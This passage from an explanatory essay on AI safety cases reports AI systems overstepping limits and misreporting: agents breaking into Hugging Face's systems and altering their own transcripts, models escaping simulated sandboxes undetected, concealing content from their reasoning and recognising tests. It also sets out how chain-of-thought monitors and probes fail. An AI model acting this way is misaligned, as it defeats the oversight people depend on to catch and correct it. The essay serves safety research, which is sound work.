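Internal evidence probably matters most at this point. In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unspoken awareness of being tested, which made the model's good behaviour in simulated scenarios less reassuring. An internal method that only ever confirmed the behavioural evidence would have been less useful.

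A search of a model's internals that finds nothing is much harder to weigh as evidence. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with its own evidence in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A safety case that relies on an interpretability search would need to specify which activations the investigators read, what they looked for, and how often the same procedure finds goals that colleagues have planted in a model.

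METR reviewed both of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other material from the company. A separate team inside Anthropic wrote its own review of the pilot report. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR reviewed a version dated 11 February 2026 and then a revised version dated 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the later version.

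METR considered the pilot review a step towards rigorous outside scrutiny, but had a serious reservation that its own procedure would not have withstood a developer who was trying to game it. METR expected verification of developers' claims to become more important over time. Verification is especially important for interpretability, because a reviewer with an unredacted report can follow the argument, but checking a claim about a model's activations requires that someone outside the team that made the claim can repeat the analysis.

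### Models that write less down

The other layers in these arguments rely heavily on the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described it as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they usually reward only its final answers. Its written reasoning can therefore contain things that training would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave, and a second model can read the reasoning and flag them.

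Monitoring the chain of thought works if the model needs to write its reasoning down. One of Nanda's arguments for it is that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to use the text for intermediate steps, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. It also helps if the model can't easily control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that frontier models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request.

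Both conditions have weakened since then. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor could use the chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from its own pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

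The institute tested how much models can do without writing anything down by asking them for only the answers to maths problems. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested reached about six minutes at most.

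Other researchers found a similar result on a wider range of tasks. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

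The institute also instructed models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to omit the content, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach and do. The monitor saw only their actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). But the 45% figure is more relevant to a safety case about deception, because a model with its own reasons to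 escape would not refuse. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model's development affect how much it can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but most of what raises them is work that developers do to make models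 more capable. The researchers call monitorability "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases and acknowledge that the company has so far relied on the chain of thought for monitorability.

If text monitors become less reliable, internal methods must catch more deception to keep the safety case from weakening. Suppose a text monitor and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive cases independently, so that 4% get past both. If models begin to write out less of their reasoning and the text monitor's miss rate rises to 60%, the probe's miss rate must fall to about 6.7%, a third of what it was, to keep the total at 4%. If the text monitor eventually caught nothing, the total miss rate would equal the probe's, and detection would depend on the probe alone.

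More reasoning inside the model also gives internal methods more to find, but they may not yet be able to find it. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes Nanda's team as judging that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complicated environments. Henry applies this to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with the message board the agents had used.

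The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed more skillful ones. Still, OpenAI said that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running during the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one.

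METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Investigators can normally recover a model's activations by rerunning it on an old transcript, but they need an unaltered transcript and a copy of the model that still runs. A developer who intends to use internal evidence after an incident therefore has to preserve both before anyone knows that an incident will happen.
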